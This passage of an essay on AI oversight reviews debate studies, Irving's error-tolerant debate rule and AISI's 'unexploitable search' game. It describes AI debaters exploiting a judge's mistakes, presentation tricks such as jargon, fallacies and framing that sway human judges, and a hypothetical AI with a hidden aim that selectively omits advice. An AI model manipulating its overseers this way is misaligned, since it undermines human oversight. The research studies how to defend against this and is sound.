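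Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people to judge debates about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate was real but modest, because judges who gave up their old beliefs and guessed between the two possible answers would have been right 50% of the time. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

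AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also describe two recent attempts to train AI systems through debate. In one, the debaters helped a weaker AI judge solve more maths problems but also learned to exploit its mistakes. In the other, debate reduced this kind of exploitation compared with a standard training method.

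Judges in these studies probably improved because of the content they heard, which included facts and objections they had not known. Carro and colleagues also used each debate with the arguments in both orders, so that position would not favour either side. This is good practice, but their average does not show how much any one judge's verdict depends on the order.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of style within debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Two AI systems argued over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people each read one debate and picked the culprit, earning a bonus if they were right. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring. They rewrote the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side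 accusing an innocent suspect.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). For a judge who would otherwise be at 50%, this is a shift of about 0.35 in log-odds, close to one standard deviation in the earlier illustration. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so it is unclear which of them worked.

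Only some of the techniques kept the content fixed. Jargon changed only the wording, and anchoring changed only where a speech brought up information already introduced in the debate. But the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, and a fallacy is a bad argument rather than a different presentation of a good one. The explanations of the story evidence therefore varied, although the evidence itself stayed the same throughout.

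The study may also make debate look weaker than it is. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged when they rewrote the debates, so an opponent could not reply to fallacies added later, although exposing fallacies is one of the main things debate is meant to do. On the other hand, the researchers selected very little. They kept a rewritten debate if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, and otherwise tried again. A debater trained against human judges would face much stronger selection.

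### Letting one debater overturn some of the answers

One response is to accept that judges make some systematic errors and design debates that tolerate them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a rule for doing this. In the debates Irving considers, two AI systems break a hard question down into small questions that people can answer, and the outcome depends on those answers. Irving assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of the small questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

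In a debate over a claim, Alice defends it and Bob attacks it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of the possible questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of the human answers.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If the case for the hospital plan depends on one answer about how to weigh heart patients against stroke patients, Bob marks that question and the case fails. If there are 11 arguments for the plan, each sufficient on its own and no two relying on the same question, at least one survives.

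Bob's list of marked questions could be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up, resetting it every time so that its answers stay consistent. Someone can then test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it does not mark too many.

The rule suits presentation effects quite well. If a particular wording makes people answer a few questions wrongly, Bob can mark those questions, and the wording no longer helps Alice. But how well the rule works depends on how one counts questions. Irving warns that people might make few errors on the questions they normally meet and many more on the strange questions that trained debaters steer them towards.

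In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε. Many of the questions that matter have no known right answers, so experiments cannot show how often people get them wrong. He also worried that the questions relevant to a given dispute might be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob could overturn every one.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by giving larger, more expert teams more time, and then compare ordinary answers with those. If that isn't possible, they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets the limit by what still allows useful progress rather than by what is safe.

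Presentation effects offer a partial way around Wei Dai's objection. Suppose researchers ask people the same yes-or-no questions in two equivalent wordings, and the answers differ on 20% of them. One answer in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so the error rates for the two wordings add up to at least 20%, and at least one of them is 10% or more. Researchers can calculate these minimums without knowing the right answers, but the actual error rates may be higher because people may give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

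It also assumes that each question has a right answer. If the director's endorsement defines the right answer, neither of two conflicting verdicts is an error, so ε doesn't measure anything.

### Taking the choice away from the system

Another approach is to stop the system from using its freedom over presentation for its own ends. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal by AISI researchers, deals with tasks that have many equally good solutions. An AI system with a hidden aim could score well on such a task every time while picking the solutions that serve its aim. For instance, it might give sound advice on which experiments to run but never mention the ones its users had overlooked.

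The proposal is a game between two AI systems, again called Alice and Bob. Bob secretly chooses a test that flags some possible outputs as "evil". Alice then produces an output. If the test does not flag it, Alice wins. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar output that scores about as well and that the test does not flag.

To apply this to presentation, suppose Alice writes the director's explanation. The score depends on accuracy, completeness and how well readers understand the plan, and counting survivors and counting deaths score equally well. If Alice always counts survivors, Bob can label that "evil", write an equally good version that counts deaths, and win every time. The same happens if she always counts deaths. Her best strategy is to choose each version half the time, so that Bob wins only half the time. With more versions and unlimited computing power, she chooses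 at random among all the high-scoring outputs.

In the earlier illustration, random choice would bring the director's chance of endorsing the plan back from 76% to 50%, so the system could no longer push her towards a particular answer. This works only if approval is not part of the system's score. If it is, the survivors version scores higher, and the system is not free to choose the other one.

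Choosing the version at random removes the system's influence, but the director's verdict would still depend on the wording she happened to get. The chances of each verdict would also depend on which versions count as different, a problem that already affects taking a majority across presentations.

A commenter on *Unexploitable search* objected that Bob can flag good features as easily as bad ones, so the game might push a well-behaved Alice into behaving badly half the time. For explanations, Bob could flag "gives numbers of patients instead of percentages". If the score did not reflect that numbers of patients are clearer, Alice would have to use percentages half the time. One reply was that most of the features Bob could flag have nothing to do with safety, so Alice could vary them and still behave well. That seems plausible for code with hidden flaws, but it is less reassuring for explanations,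 where clarity is important and hard to score.

The same commenter preferred to penalise the system for departing from what a careful human would write. This would rule out strange wordings that only a machine would find, but the system would also pick up human habits, including describing plans one likes in terms of their successes. The proposal leaves open whether the game still works when Alice and Bob have limited computing power. In the discussion, a co-author suggested testing it on a model that has learned to write code with vulnerabilities, to see whether playing the game removes that habit.

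### Experiments with small changes

All of these remedies would be easier to judge if we knew how much small changes in presentation affect people who supervise AI systems. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities, calls for experiments to measure this. Methods for supervising advanced AI depend on stability, meaning that a small change in the input should not drastically change the result. Since it may be impossible to prove that a method is stable, AISI wants researchers to make small changes and observe what happens when people use it. AISI knew of no earlier work on this question when it wrote the list.

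The study by Liu and colleagues is a start, although its changes were not small and some altered the arguments. A stricter version would keep a debate's facts and arguments the same and vary only wording, order or layout. It would also have to let the opponent respond to the changes, and to include some questions of value alongside questions with known answers. Detecting a shift of 0.3 in log-odds would take nearly four times as many people as Liu and colleagues had.

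Random changes would show how widely verdicts spread, which the calculation at the start of this section had to assume, but not how far a system could move people by searching for the most effective change. To measure that, researchers would need to let an AI system search for the most effective presentation with the content held fixed, then test the result on people whose reactions weren't used in the search. Otherwise, some of the apparent effect would be luck, because the presentation that does best in one sample usually does less well in the next.
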